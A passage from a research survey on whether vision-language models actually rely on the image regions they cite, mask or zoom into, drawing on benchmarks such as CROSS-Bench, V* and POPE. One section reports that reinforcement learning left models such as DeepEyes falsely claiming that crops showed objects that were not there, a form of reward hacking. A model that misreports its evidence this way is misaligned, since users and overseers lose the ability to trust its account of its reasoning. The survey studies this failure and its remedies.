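| SNLI-VE | 0.26 | 0.13 |

For every model on both datasets, explanations written after the answer identified what influenced it more accurately than explanations written before it. Writing an explanation too late to influence the answer therefore doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

The study also shows why edited images need a control, even when they look natural. When the researchers told the editor to leave 500 images unchanged, Qwen3.5-9B's top answer still changed in 3.6% of cases if it answered before reasoning, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object. When the model reasoned first, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. So about two fifths of the changes after an object's removal could have happened without it when the model answered first, and about three fifths when it reasoned first.

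These results do not show whether the answers of the largest commercial models depend on the regions they cite. The studies by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy and by Lan and colleagues cover only open models. Ding and colleagues included a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but tested its verbal explanations rather than its boxes.

### Evidence that supports the wrong answer

If a model says the boy's blue umbrella is "red" because it looked at the woman's red one, it would pass the self-citation test, since masking her umbrella would change the answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* introduces CROSS-Bench, which tests whether each piece of evidence makes the model favour the answer that the evidence supports.

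The tests give a model an extra observation about part of an image and compare its answer probabilities with those it gave without the observation. In the umbrella scene, the expected effects are:

| Question | Observation | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the boy's umbrella? | The boy's umbrella is blue | "Blue" becomes more likely |
| What colour is the boy's umbrella? | The woman's umbrella is red | None |
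| What colour is the woman's umbrella? | The woman's umbrella is red | "Red" becomes more likely |

The last two rows have the same observation, so whether it is relevant depends only on the question. A model that ignored all observations would pass the middle row, and one that always leaned towards "blue" would pass the top row, but neither would pass the bottom row.

CROSS-Bench has four measures besides accuracy:

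- Clean gain is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer when the evidence is valid.
- Invalid activity is the largest shift in the probabilities that any kind of invalid evidence causes, averaged over the problems.
- Transfer is the rise in the new correct answer after the question changes, divided by the rise that valid evidence first gave the original answer. It can't exceed 1.
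- Leakage is any rise that remains on the original answer after the question changes, divided by the same number.

Suppose the options are blue, red and green, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 before any observation. Seeing the boy's umbrella raises "blue" by 0.30 to 0.70. When the question is about the woman and the observation concerns her umbrella, "red" rises by 0.15 to 0.55 and "blue" by 0.03 to 0.43. Dividing these two rises by 0.30 gives a transfer of 0.5 and a leakage of 0.1.

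The benchmark contains 28,000 problems, but the tests with altered evidence use 960 of them, and only 707 of those allow the question to change in this way. These are the results for two released models that reason with image regions and for three ways of adding evidence to Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| System | Correct answers | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 75.1% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| TreeVGR | 74.0% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
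| Unconstrained Fusion | 84.6% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Capacity-matched Fusion | 84.3% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The last three systems receive the same observations and differ only in how they combine them. Unconstrained Fusion has the highest accuracy but almost no transfer, so its evidence mostly still favours "blue" when the question is about the woman. This doesn't lower its accuracy score, which uses only the original questions.

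RIVET, the paper's own method, records where each observation came from and whose umbrella it describes, then weighs all the observations separately for each possible answer. Shuffling those records barely lowered accuracy on the full test set, from 71.3% to 71.0%, but reduced transfer from 0.65 to 0.30. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has matched the evidence to the right person.

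Misreading the image explains only a small part of the poor transfer. Giving Capacity-matched Fusion the true colours and other visible states instead of its predicted ones raised its transfer from 0.51 to 0.56.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each system's transfer score covers only the problems on which valid evidence had helped that system, although the fusion methods ranked the same on the problems they shared. The score also compares probabilities for the new question with those for the original. DeepEyes and TreeVGR read the new question themselves, so part of their transfer may come from the question rather than the evidence. On a separate set of 320 problems, RIVET's transfer was 0.56 and Capacity-matched Fusion's was 0.45, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

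### Finding the important region by masking

A researcher can also use masking to find the region that mattered, without asking the model for a citation. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, do this with a method called MedFocus. It outlines 11 anatomical regions in an X-ray, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and blacks out the bounding box of each region in turn. It also tries some combinations, such as both lungs. The score of a region $c$ is the total drop in the log-probability of the model's original output:

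$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log P(y_t \mid x) - \log P(y_t \mid x_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $x_c$ is the X-ray with region $c$ blacked out, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the output. The question and the earlier tokens stay the same. If the output is the single word "yes" and masking the heart lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3, the heart scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. MedFocus returns the box with the highest score, or the whole image if no mask lowers the probability to less than 75% of its original value.

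To evaluate such methods, the researchers needed regions that a model's answer was known to depend on. They took questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes, and kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the editor altered everything outside the box. This left 1,880 cases for six open models answering directly. Few questions passed (2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so the results apply to a small and unusually clear-cut group.

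The table shows the mean IoU with the expert boxes on three X-ray datasets, in percent:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

MedFocus did better than the heat maps on all three datasets. Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly 100% of the expert boxes, but its low IoU means it also highlighted a lot outside them. Occlusion, which masks parts of the image without regard to anatomy, came close to MedFocus on VinDr-CXR. The heat maps' scores also depend on the threshold used to turn the maps into boxes. Tuning that threshold raised occlusion's average IoU from 20.4 to 25.8, still well below MedFocus's 37.9.

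Part of MedFocus's lead may come from the choice of regions. ImaGenome defines all 11 of them, and MedFocus has its largest lead on that dataset. But the regions MedFocus picks seem to affect the models' answers. Blacking out the chosen region lowered the probability of the answer far more than blacking out an equal area elsewhere.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to region citations. When the researchers asked the models which region supported their answers, the models drew boxes that had almost no overlap with the regions that tests showed the answers depended on. The models may be bad at writing coordinates for X-rays. Their answers depended on the right place even though their citations missed it, whereas the NExT-QA models cited plausible places that had little effect on their answers.

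Masking results can also serve as training data. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a segmentation program to propose regions and an image generator to repaint them. The generator receives a list of things to add or avoid so that the correct answer becomes false. A region becomes a label only if repainting it makes each of two large Qwen models less confident in the correct answer.

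This produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 questions. The other questions may have had evidence in several places, or evidence that the segmentation program didn't isolate. Jojic and colleagues used the labels in three existing training methods and compared them with boxes that other models had proposed. Theirs were the only automatic labels that consistently improved accuracy over training on answers alone. This suggests that the labels contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the trained models' answers depended on the labelled regions. Shrestha and colleagues had earlier found that training on irrelevant regions could raise accuracy just as much.

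### Attention to the right evidence

Measuring attention takes less compute than masking because it needs only one run of the model. But *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. If attention falls on the woman's umbrella whether the model's output is "red" or "blue", we can't tell from attention whether the umbrella determined the answer. Later layers may make little use of the information attention brings in.

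A position in the network may also contain information from elsewhere in the image. Lan and colleagues point out that the encoder mixes information between squares before the language model receives them. This may help explain why deleting 75% of the image tokens at random lowered accuracy on POPE by only about three points for two of their models.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) measured a visual token's influence by corrupting the image, restoring that token's original internal state, and checking how much of the original output came back. In CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, a token's influence barely correlated with its overlap with the target object (0.06 over 100 examples). The correlations for six larger models were all below 0.1.

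These results are preliminary, and the overlap measure makes some of them hard to interpret. One highly influential token had an IoU of only 0.049 with the target box. Kumar S and colleagues present this as a mismatch, but the token may have been on the target, because each token covers one square of the image, and a square completely inside a box twenty squares in size has an IoU of 0.05. Other influential tokens had no overlap with the target, which is better evidence that information about an object spreads beyond its outline. Blacking out pixels avoids this problem because it removes the object before the encoder can spread information about it to other squares.

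## Whether models use the regions they zoom into

A crop-and-zoom model receives the region it selects as a separate image, so researchers can test whether its answer depends on that region by returning a different crop. This test is cleaner than masking because it leaves the original image intact. If the answer changes, a black rectangle or missing context in that image can't be the reason.

The model can also get the answer from the original image, which remains intact. Suppose a model requests a crop of the woman's umbrella, receives a patch of pavement instead, and still answers "red". It may have ignored the crop, detected the mismatch and read the colour from the full photograph, or chosen "red" before requesting the crop. The swap therefore tests whether the answer depended on the crop, not whether it depended on the umbrella.

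### Misplaced crops and planted errors

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran this test on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They used V\* Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which has images in 4K and 8K resolution. For each response that included a zoom, they made one of two changes before the model gave its final answer:

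- **A misplaced crop.** A program moved and resized the requested box until its IoU with the original box was below 0.1, and returned that part of the image. The model's written reasoning stayed the same.
- **A planted error.** GPT-4o changed one detail in the written reasoning, such as the colour of an object, and the crop stayed the same.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

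| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy before | Misplaced crop | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | DeepEyes | 89.0% | −1.0 | −13.1 |
| V\* | Pixel Reasoner | 87.4% | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | 76.3% | −0.8 | −13.3 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel Reasoner | 76.1% | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | 70.8% | +0.1 | −9.0 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel Reasoner | 73.7% | −0.6 | −3.2 |

All six drops from planted errors were statistically significant, and none of the changes from misplaced crops were.

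The published figures show that few of DeepEyes's answers on V\* switched between correct and wrong, so the small net change does not hide many switches in opposite directions. The percentages fit a set of 191 questions, and the reported p-value of 0.6875 matches an exact test in which four correct answers became wrong, two wrong answers became correct, and the other 185 did not switch. Replacing the crops with random noise also had little effect on V\*, lowering DeepEyes's accuracy by 0.5 points and raising Pixel Reasoner's by about the same amount.

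The comparison between crops and text is not entirely fair. GPT-4o's instructions required each planted error to match one of the wrong answer options, so the altered text supported a particular wrong answer, whereas a misplaced crop usually shows something irrelevant. If the question is about a green cart and the planted word is "red", a crop of a red cart would be a closer match.

Liu and colleagues' results support the conclusion that the models rarely need the crops, but not the paper's broader conclusion that they largely ignore visual evidence. The models answer almost nine in ten V\* questions correctly, which they could hardly do without using the photograph itself.

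### Whether the crops contained the evidence

A crop might have no effect because it shows nothing useful. To check this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the original crops in two ways. A crop was relevant if it supported everything the model's answer claimed, and sufficient if GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crop and its coordinates alone. These are the shares of responses that passed, in percent:

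| Model | V\* relevant | V\* sufficient | 4K relevant | 4K sufficient | 8K relevant | 8K sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0 | 59.4 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 26.2 | 41.0 | 32.4 | 41.6 | 21.9 | 34.0 |

People who labelled the same crops agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time on V\* and 86% to 88% on samples from HR-Bench. They sometimes judged more crops relevant than GPT-4o did, as with Pixel Reasoner's V\* crops, 37.2% of which they judged relevant.

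Many crops therefore didn't support the answer, but poor crops don't fully explain why swapping them made so little difference. On V\* questions about an attribute of one object, 85.4% of DeepEyes's crops were sufficient. Misplacing the crops on those questions reduced its number of correct answers by a net of one. Most of these crops would have let a reader verify the answer, even though the model could give the same answer without them.

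DeepEyes's crops were much worse on V\* questions about how two objects are arranged, where only 19.4% were sufficient. Its crops cover 0.7% of the image on average, compared with 9.9% for Pixel Reasoner, and a crop that small often can't include both objects. DeepEyes still answered 86.8% of these questions correctly, presumably by using the full photograph. This fits its results on ViEBench, where it often answered correctly after cropping the wrong region.

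### What models claim to see in a crop

A model usually comments on a crop before it answers, and a reader may rely on that comment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether such comments are true. They let a model work on a V\* question until its first zoom. In place of the requested crop, they then returned either a crop centred on the target object, a random crop without that object, or a plain grey or black image. A judge model decided whether the next part of the response claimed the object was visible.

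Besides DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, they tested CodeV, a model whose training rewards zooming into the correct region. The table shows how often each model made a false statement:

| Model | Denied a visible object | Claimed to see it in a random crop | In a grey image | In a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
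| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Either error rate is misleading on its own. DeepEyes almost never missed a visible object, but only because it reported the object as present in nearly every image. CodeV almost never reported an absent object as present, but it also missed most of the visible ones. With equal numbers of correct and random crops, DeepEyes was right about the object's presence 50.0% of the time and CodeV 55.2%, both close to chance.

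Pixel Reasoner rejected 43% of random crops but only 5% of blank images, although blank images should be the easiest to reject. This may be because a random crop shows something that contradicts the model's expectation and a blank image doesn't. Similarly, Lan and colleagues found that models kept answering "yes" about photographs that were mostly black.

Four people labelled 672 of these responses, including some to the models' own crops. On the substituted images, the judge agreed with them 95.6% of the time. They also recorded what each model did after a crop that missed the object. DeepEyes continued as if the object were there in 91% of cases. CodeV requested another crop in 76% of cases, but this may not reflect good judgement, because it also tends to reject crops that do contain the object.

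Zooming itself added little accuracy. DeepEyes and CodeV zoomed on more than 94% of questions on V\* and both versions of HR-Bench. Zhao and colleagues report the same for Pixel Reasoner, but in their detailed results it zoomed on 76% of questions on V\*, 52% on HR-Bench 4K and 41% on 8K. When they reran all three models without the zoom tool, accuracy fell by at most 3.0 points, for CodeV on V\*, and rose by 2.0 points for DeepEyes on V\*.

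### Two meanings of "faithful"

Both papers call these models unfaithful, but their experiments measure different things. The crop swaps by Liu and colleagues test dependence, which is whether the answer would change with a different crop. Zhao and colleagues call a model faithful if its reasoning and answer are consistent with what the crop shows, and their main test covers only the model's statement about whether the object is there. A model can pass one test and fail the other, as these possible responses to a question about the woman's red umbrella show:

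| Crop returned | Response | Is the statement about the crop true? | Did the answer depend on the crop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | "The crop shows her red umbrella." Answer: red | No | No |
| Pavement | "The crop shows pavement, but the full photo shows a red umbrella." Answer: red | Yes | No |
| Another woman's green umbrella | "The crop shows her umbrella, which is green." Answer: green | No | Yes |
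| Pavement | "The crop shows pavement, so I can't tell." Answer: unknown | Yes | Yes |

DeepEyes usually behaves as in the first row. The behavior in the second row is better, but a test that only compares answers can't distinguish the two.

A model that reads its crops well may look as if it ignores them when a researcher replaces a crop to see whether the answer changes. FaithTwI, which Zhao and colleagues trained to describe crops truthfully, zoomed again in 92% of cases when its first crop missed the object. If the researcher replaces only the first crop, the next zoom returns a real crop, which usually shows the object. FaithTwI's answer may stay the same because it detected the bad crop and zoomed again.

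A model can also make true statements about a crop that doesn't affect its answer. Zhao and colleagues note that their scores measure only the first response after a crop, not the crop's effect on the final answer.

### How training could produce false claims

DeepEyes learned to zoom through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. If a green cart is clearly visible in the full image, the model can crop a wall, write that the crop shows the cart, and still correctly answer "green". It earns the same reward as it would for reading a crop carefully, so training doesn't discourage the false claim. As the model gets better at reading full images, it can answer more questions without relying on its crops.

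Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way to see whether training follows this pattern. Over 80 training steps, its accuracy on V\* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Its rate of false claims about crops that missed the object rose from 51.7% to 100%, and its rate of false denials fell from 24.6% to zero.

Zhao and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis. The two trends fit it, but they come from a single training run, and many things change during training.

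They also found that DeepEyes often commits to an answer too early. On 88.0% of V\* questions, it gave an answer in its reasoning before receiving any crop, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. So on about 84% of questions, the model had in effect decided before the crop arrived. This could also explain why misplaced crops hardly affected DeepEyes, while errors in its text did affect it. It explains less about the other two models, since Pixel Reasoner answered before the crop on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

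Liu and colleagues blame rewards that encourage zooming regardless of what the zoom shows. They trained the same starting model under different rewards and measured the share of sufficient crops on V\*. The share was 28.8% with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting, and 7.9% with the reward scheme from Pixel Reasoner, which also encourages zooming. This experiment tests the cause more directly than the DeepEyes training curve does, but it measures the quality of the crops, not the model's statements about them.

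### Rewarding crops that are sufficient and small

One remedy is to reward the crop itself. Liu and colleagues call their version Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM) learning, after a theory of causation in epidemiology. It adds a bonus to the usual rewards:

$$R = r_{acc} + r_{format} + 0.5 \cdot r_s \cdot r_m$$

The term $r_s$ is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_m$ rewards small crops. The model produces several responses to each question, and $r_m$ is the average number of image tokens in their crops divided by the number in the crops of the response being scored, capped at 2.

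If the average is 400 tokens, a sufficient crop of 250 tokens receives a bonus of 0.5 × (400/250) = 0.8. A sufficient crop of 1,000 tokens receives 0.2, and an insufficient crop receives nothing. Without the size term, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop twice on nearly every question.

SCCM clearly improved the crops on V\*. GPT-4o judged 75.9% of them sufficient, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner, and human labels gave a similar gap (71.7% and 43.7%). SCCM's accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner and 89.0% for DeepEyes. But on HR-Bench 4K questions about several objects, only 32.3% of SCCM's crops were sufficient, a slightly smaller share than Pixel Reasoner's.

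The judge's scores measure almost exactly what the training rewarded, so the crop swaps are a more independent test. Misplaced crops lowered SCCM's accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points and Pixel Reasoner's by 1.6. The published figures are consistent with seven of SCCM's 174 correct answers becoming wrong and no wrong answers becoming correct. The effect is statistically significant, but the other 167 answers would have stayed correct despite the misplaced crops.

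On HR-Bench, the average drops were 0.6 points at 4K and 1.7 at 8K, and neither was significant. Using noise instead of misplaced crops on V\* led to a drop of 3.1 points, and masking the object inside the crop led to a drop of 2.6, but these weren't significant either.

SCCM's answers also became more sensitive to the text. Planted errors lowered its score by 17.8 points on V\* and 16.9 on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 8.2 and 3.2 for Pixel Reasoner. Training therefore didn't shift the model's reliance from its text to its crops. The reward does little to encourage this, because $r_s$ measures whether another model can use the crop. As with overlap rewards, a model can earn the full bonus without itself using the region.

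In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead reward the location of each zoom, using a method called Visual Rationale Learning (ViRL). A zoom earns a positive reward if its IoU with a reference box exceeds a threshold and a negative reward otherwise, with extra credit for closer matches and a penalty for redundant zooms. Accurate zooms also receive more of the credit than inaccurate ones when a response succeeds and less of the blame when it fails. Most overlap rewards apply only to the response as a whole.

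ViRL answered 90.1% of V\* questions correctly. By the same paper's count, DeepEyes answered 89.1% correctly, although only 57% of its zooms were accurate. These zoom scores come from box overlap, not from an intervention. CodeV's results are a reason for caution about this approach, because its training also rewarded zooming into the right region, yet it denied most of the objects it had zoomed in on.

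### Training on images without the evidence

Another remedy deals with the rival source by removing the evidence from the original image. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, built about 100,000 training images for this purpose. A language model lists the things a question refers to, and a detector finds them. The pipeline then uses the image in three forms:

| Training image | Rewarded answer | Penalised answer |
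|---|---|---|
| Original | The correct answer | "Unknown" |
| Evidence masked | "Unknown" | Any other answer, especially the correct one |
| Irrelevant regions masked | The correct answer | "Unknown" |

The last row is a control that stops the model from learning to abstain whenever it sees a mask. A separate reward increases with the overlap between the evidence and the boxes that the model writes before its answer. DeFacto doesn't receive crops, so its results concern dependence on the evidence in the original image.

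The harsher penalty for a correct answer targets lucky guesses, but it could also discourage sound inferences from what surrounds the mask.

DeFacto was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, on all 15 question-answering datasets in the main comparison. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on science questions to 17.7 on forms. Xu and colleagues had people mark the evidence for 1,500 questions and then masked it. DeFacto answered "unknown" 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT, a model that writes boxes in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the whole image, DeFacto abstained only 61.4% of the time, so it answered almost two in five questions without the original image.

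This is a real intervention, but it lacks the control used in training. Xu and colleagues don't report how often DeFacto answers "unknown" to the same questions when the mask covers something irrelevant, so part of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to abstain whenever an image is damaged. DeFacto had also been trained on this exact task, while DeepEyes had not.

On the unmasked questions, DeFacto gave a right answer with a wrong region 5.6% of the time, about half as often as DeepEyes (11.0%). DeFacto got both the answer and the region wrong 21.5% of the time, and only the answer wrong 1.3% of the time. If these categories covered every error, 77% of its answers would be correct, but the paper reports 60.8%, so the categories must leave out some responses.

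*Faithful-MR1* (2026) also trains with masked images, but uses them to identify which words in a response depend on vision. It first teaches a model to direct the attention of a special token to the evidence. It then compares the model's word probabilities on the original image with those on a copy whose evidence is masked, and selects the words whose probabilities change most. A correct response earns an extra reward if the model's attention to the image averages more than twice as high at those words as at other words.

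On seven benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.5 to 51.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same examples reached 47.9. The paper measures faithfulness with a judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, which lists the facts in a diagram that matter for a problem. The judge then checks which of these facts the response states correctly, and which of the correctly stated facts the derivation uses. The share of correctly stated facts that the derivation uses rose from 63.3% to 66.7%.

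But the model also stated fewer of the facts correctly, 61.3% after training compared with 65.2% before. Multiplying the two shares shows that it both stated and used 41% of all the facts, the same as before training. Accuracy on these problems still rose from 26.5% to 45.1%, so most of that gain must have come from something else. The masked images guided the training, but *Faithful-MR1* doesn't report a masking test of the finished model's answers.

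### Choosing questions that need a zoom

If easy questions teach models to ignore crops, developers could train on questions for which the crop helps. Zhao and colleagues built FaithTwI around this idea. They generated questions about objects no larger than 64 × 64 pixels, with the correct crop stored alongside each one. Before using a question, they had the current version of the model answer it with and without that crop, and kept it only if

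$$\text{accuracy with image and crop} - \text{accuracy with image alone} \geq \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a fixed minimum gain. The check continues throughout training, so a question that was once hard enough can drop out later. Only 22.6% of the checks led to a question being used.

The method has three other parts:

- Before reinforcement learning, the model studies 1,000 worked examples. Some show it noticing that a crop has missed the object and zooming again.
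- Some training questions have no answer because the evidence is hidden, and the model should say so.
- An "adaptiveness reward" favours correct answers without a zoom on questions that the model can already answer reliably that way.

FaithTwI denied a visible object in 8.7% of cases and claimed to see an absent one in 2.2%. To get these figures, the researchers swapped the crop and used a judge model to assess the response. Human labels on a smaller sample gave error rates of 12.1% and 6.9%.

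FaithTwI's zooms also contributed more to its accuracy than DeepEyes's did. On HR-Bench 8K, FaithTwI scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 for DeepEyes. Access to crops therefore helped, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how swapping the crops affected final answers.

FaithTwI can still be too cautious. When its own first crop missed the object, it zoomed again but then declared the question unanswerable in 48.5% of cases. Such misses were rare, however, with only 22 in the main test of its own crops.

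The researchers also trained versions without some of the parts, and the results cast doubt on their explanation of the cause:

| Version | Denied a visible object | Claimed to see an absent one |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| No adaptiveness reward | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| No question selection or adaptiveness reward | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| No unanswerable questions | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| No worked examples | 0.0% | 96.3% |

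Without the worked examples, the model made false claims almost as often as DeepEyes, even though it trained on questions chosen by the selection rule. With the examples but without selection or the adaptiveness reward, it made false claims only 7.4% of the time. Most of the improvement in truthfulness therefore seems to come from showing the model how to respond to a bad crop. Selection and the adaptiveness reward had a clearer effect on accuracy, which fell from 77.3% to 71.9% on HR-Bench 8K without them.

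These results don't refute the hypothesis, because even the unselected questions concerned tiny objects, and many of them probably needed a zoom. A direct test would train a model on the same worked examples, then on DeepEyes's easier questions with no reward for avoiding the tool. Zhao and colleagues trained a version on DeepEyes's questions but kept the adaptiveness reward. By step 13 the model was zooming on fewer than 1% of questions, so it produced almost no crops that it could describe falsely.

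## Whether grounding reduces hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that the image does not bear out, such as a caption that mentions a dog when no dog is there. Developers often claim that grounding reduces hallucination, but they use the word for three different practices, each with its own supposed mechanism:

| Practice | Why it might reduce hallucination |
|---|---|
| Training a model to match phrases with regions | The model has to learn more detail than a general caption needs, and may learn not to mention things it can't place. |
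| Asking a model for boxes as it writes | The model has to find a place for each thing it mentions, so it may leave out things that have none. |
| Checking finished text against regions | A separate program may fail to find an object that the model invented. |

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Training with boxes could improve a model's plain captions even if the model outputs no boxes afterward, and a checking program can work on a model trained without boxes. All three claims concern false statements about the image, whereas the "attribution hallucinations" in CiteVQA are correct answers with wrong citations.

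### Yes-or-no questions and free captions

Most of the evidence comes from two measures, which Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš describe and criticise in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024). The first is POPE, the set of questions such as "Is there an umbrella in the image?" that Lan and colleagues used for their masking tests. Its photographs come from MSCOCO, a large collection in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. For questions whose correct answer is "no", POPE picks an absent object at random, from the most common kinds, or from kinds that often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The third method, which POPE calls adversarial, might produce a question about a fork when the photograph shows a plate but no fork. The score is the share of correct answers.

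The second measure, CHAIR, applies to captions that a model writes freely. A program picks out the objects that the caption mentions and compares them with the labels:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

If a caption names a woman, an umbrella and a dog, but the image has no dog, the CHAIR score is 1/3. A variant, $\text{CHAIR}_s$, is the share of captions with at least one invented object. Geigle and colleagues leave it out because a long caption is likely to contain at least one, which hides differences between models.

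POPE and CHAIR can disagree because POPE's questions specify the object, while CHAIR scores whichever objects the model mentions in a caption. A model might wrongly say "yes" when asked whether an image contains a fork, but never mention a fork in a caption. It might also write "a woman walks her dog" because those words often go together, then correctly say there is no dog when asked directly.

POPE also counts a "no" about a visible umbrella as an error, while CHAIR ignores objects the caption leaves out. The caption "a woman" can therefore get a perfect CHAIR score of 0, which means little without coverage, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions.

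### Training on boxes

Geigle and colleagues tested the first claim by training otherwise identical models with and without grounding tasks. They connected the same image encoder to three language models: Vicuna 1.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They also built a second Vicuna model with a resampler, a connector that compresses the image into 32 tokens.

Every version was trained on 400,000 short captions, 23,000 long ones and 170,000 yes-or-no questions. Some were also trained on 640,000 referring expressions, for which the model either finds the box that matches a description or describes a given box. Others were also trained on 150,000 Flickr30k Entities captions with the boxes written into the text, and some on both.

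The models had seen MSCOCO in training, so testing on MSCOCO alone would probably make them look too reliable. Geigle and colleagues therefore added 5,386 photographs from Objects365, which labels 365 kinds of object. They also changed CHAIR to compare the meaning of each noun phrase with the objects in the image first, and with absent objects only if none of those fits. This way, "sofa" doesn't count as a hallucination when the label is "couch".

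These are the percentages of mentioned objects that were absent from the Objects365 photographs, for captions of about ten words:

| Language model | No grounding | Referring expressions | Captions with boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| Vicuna | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Vicuna with resampler | 15.8 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

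On MSCOCO, the rates were between 3% and 5% for every version. Objects365 has more labels, so a caption can be wrong in more ways, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When POPE-style questions covered only the 80 MSCOCO object categories, the ungrounded Vicuna answered 81.4% of the adversarial questions correctly on MSCOCO photographs and 70.8% on Objects365 photographs.

Geigle and colleagues conclude that grounding has little to no effect on hallucination. That fairly summarizes the table as a whole, although Llama-3 may be an exception. Each rate is based on about 10,000 object mentions, so the choice of photographs alone could produce differences of up to about 0.9 points. Llama-3 improved by 2.0 points with both kinds of grounding, without naming fewer objects. In captions of about 100 words, its hallucination rate fell from 30.8% to 26.4%.

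Other results count against a real benefit. The same training raised the resampler model's hallucination rate in long captions from 31.5% to 35.1%, and barely changed the rates for Phi-3 and the ordinary Vicuna. Geigle and colleagues also used FaithScore, which splits a caption into single facts, including colours and relations, and has another model check each one. The FaithScore accuracy of Llama-3's short captions fell slightly, from 88.7% to 88.0%. The difference in CHAIR may therefore be due to chance in training.

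The models learned to place boxes. Vicuna trained on referring expressions alone found 61.9% of the described objects in RefCOCO at an IoU of at least 0.5, and adding captions with boxes raised this to 73.7%. Hallucination on Objects365 fell only from 12.9% to 12.6% between these two versions.

The POPE results show how one measure could suggest a benefit that isn't there. This table gives the accuracy on the 285 kinds of object that MSCOCO doesn't label, before and after adding referring expressions:

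| Language model | Random objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 78.5% → 70.5% | 58.2% → 64.6% |
| Phi-3 | 79.1% → 75.2% | 66.4% → 68.8% |
| Vicuna | 78.8% → 76.0% | 64.1% → 65.8% |
| Vicuna with resampler | 76.6% → 69.1% | 57.8% → 62.3% |

All four models got better at the adversarial questions and worse at the random ones. A stronger tendency to answer "no" would explain both changes. A model that says "no" more often gives fewer correct answers about objects that are present, and it improves most on questions about absent objects that are easy to mistake for present ones. The average over all three kinds of question fell slightly for every model. A researcher who looked only at the adversarial scores would miss this drop and conclude that grounding works.

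Geigle and colleagues criticise earlier positive results from the developers of models such as Shikra and Ferret for relying mainly on yes-or-no questions and MSCOCO photographs. Yes-or-no questions are an untested substitute for examining what a model writes freely, and most models have trained on MSCOCO. These criticisms weaken the earlier evidence but don't show that those models gained nothing from grounding. Geigle and colleagues trained on less data and for fewer steps than many developers, and they acknowledge that more grounding training might help.

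More recent results on documents are similar, though they measure answer quality rather than invented objects. Training on the evidence boxes in *DocAttriBench* made newer models better at drawing such boxes but did not improve their answers overall.

### Boxes written into the caption

To test the second claim, Geigle and colleagues asked the models trained on captions with boxes to write such captions for the same photographs. The table compares these with the models' plain captions on Objects365. "Both" means the model was also trained on referring expressions.

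| Model and grounding training | Absent objects | Coverage | Objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
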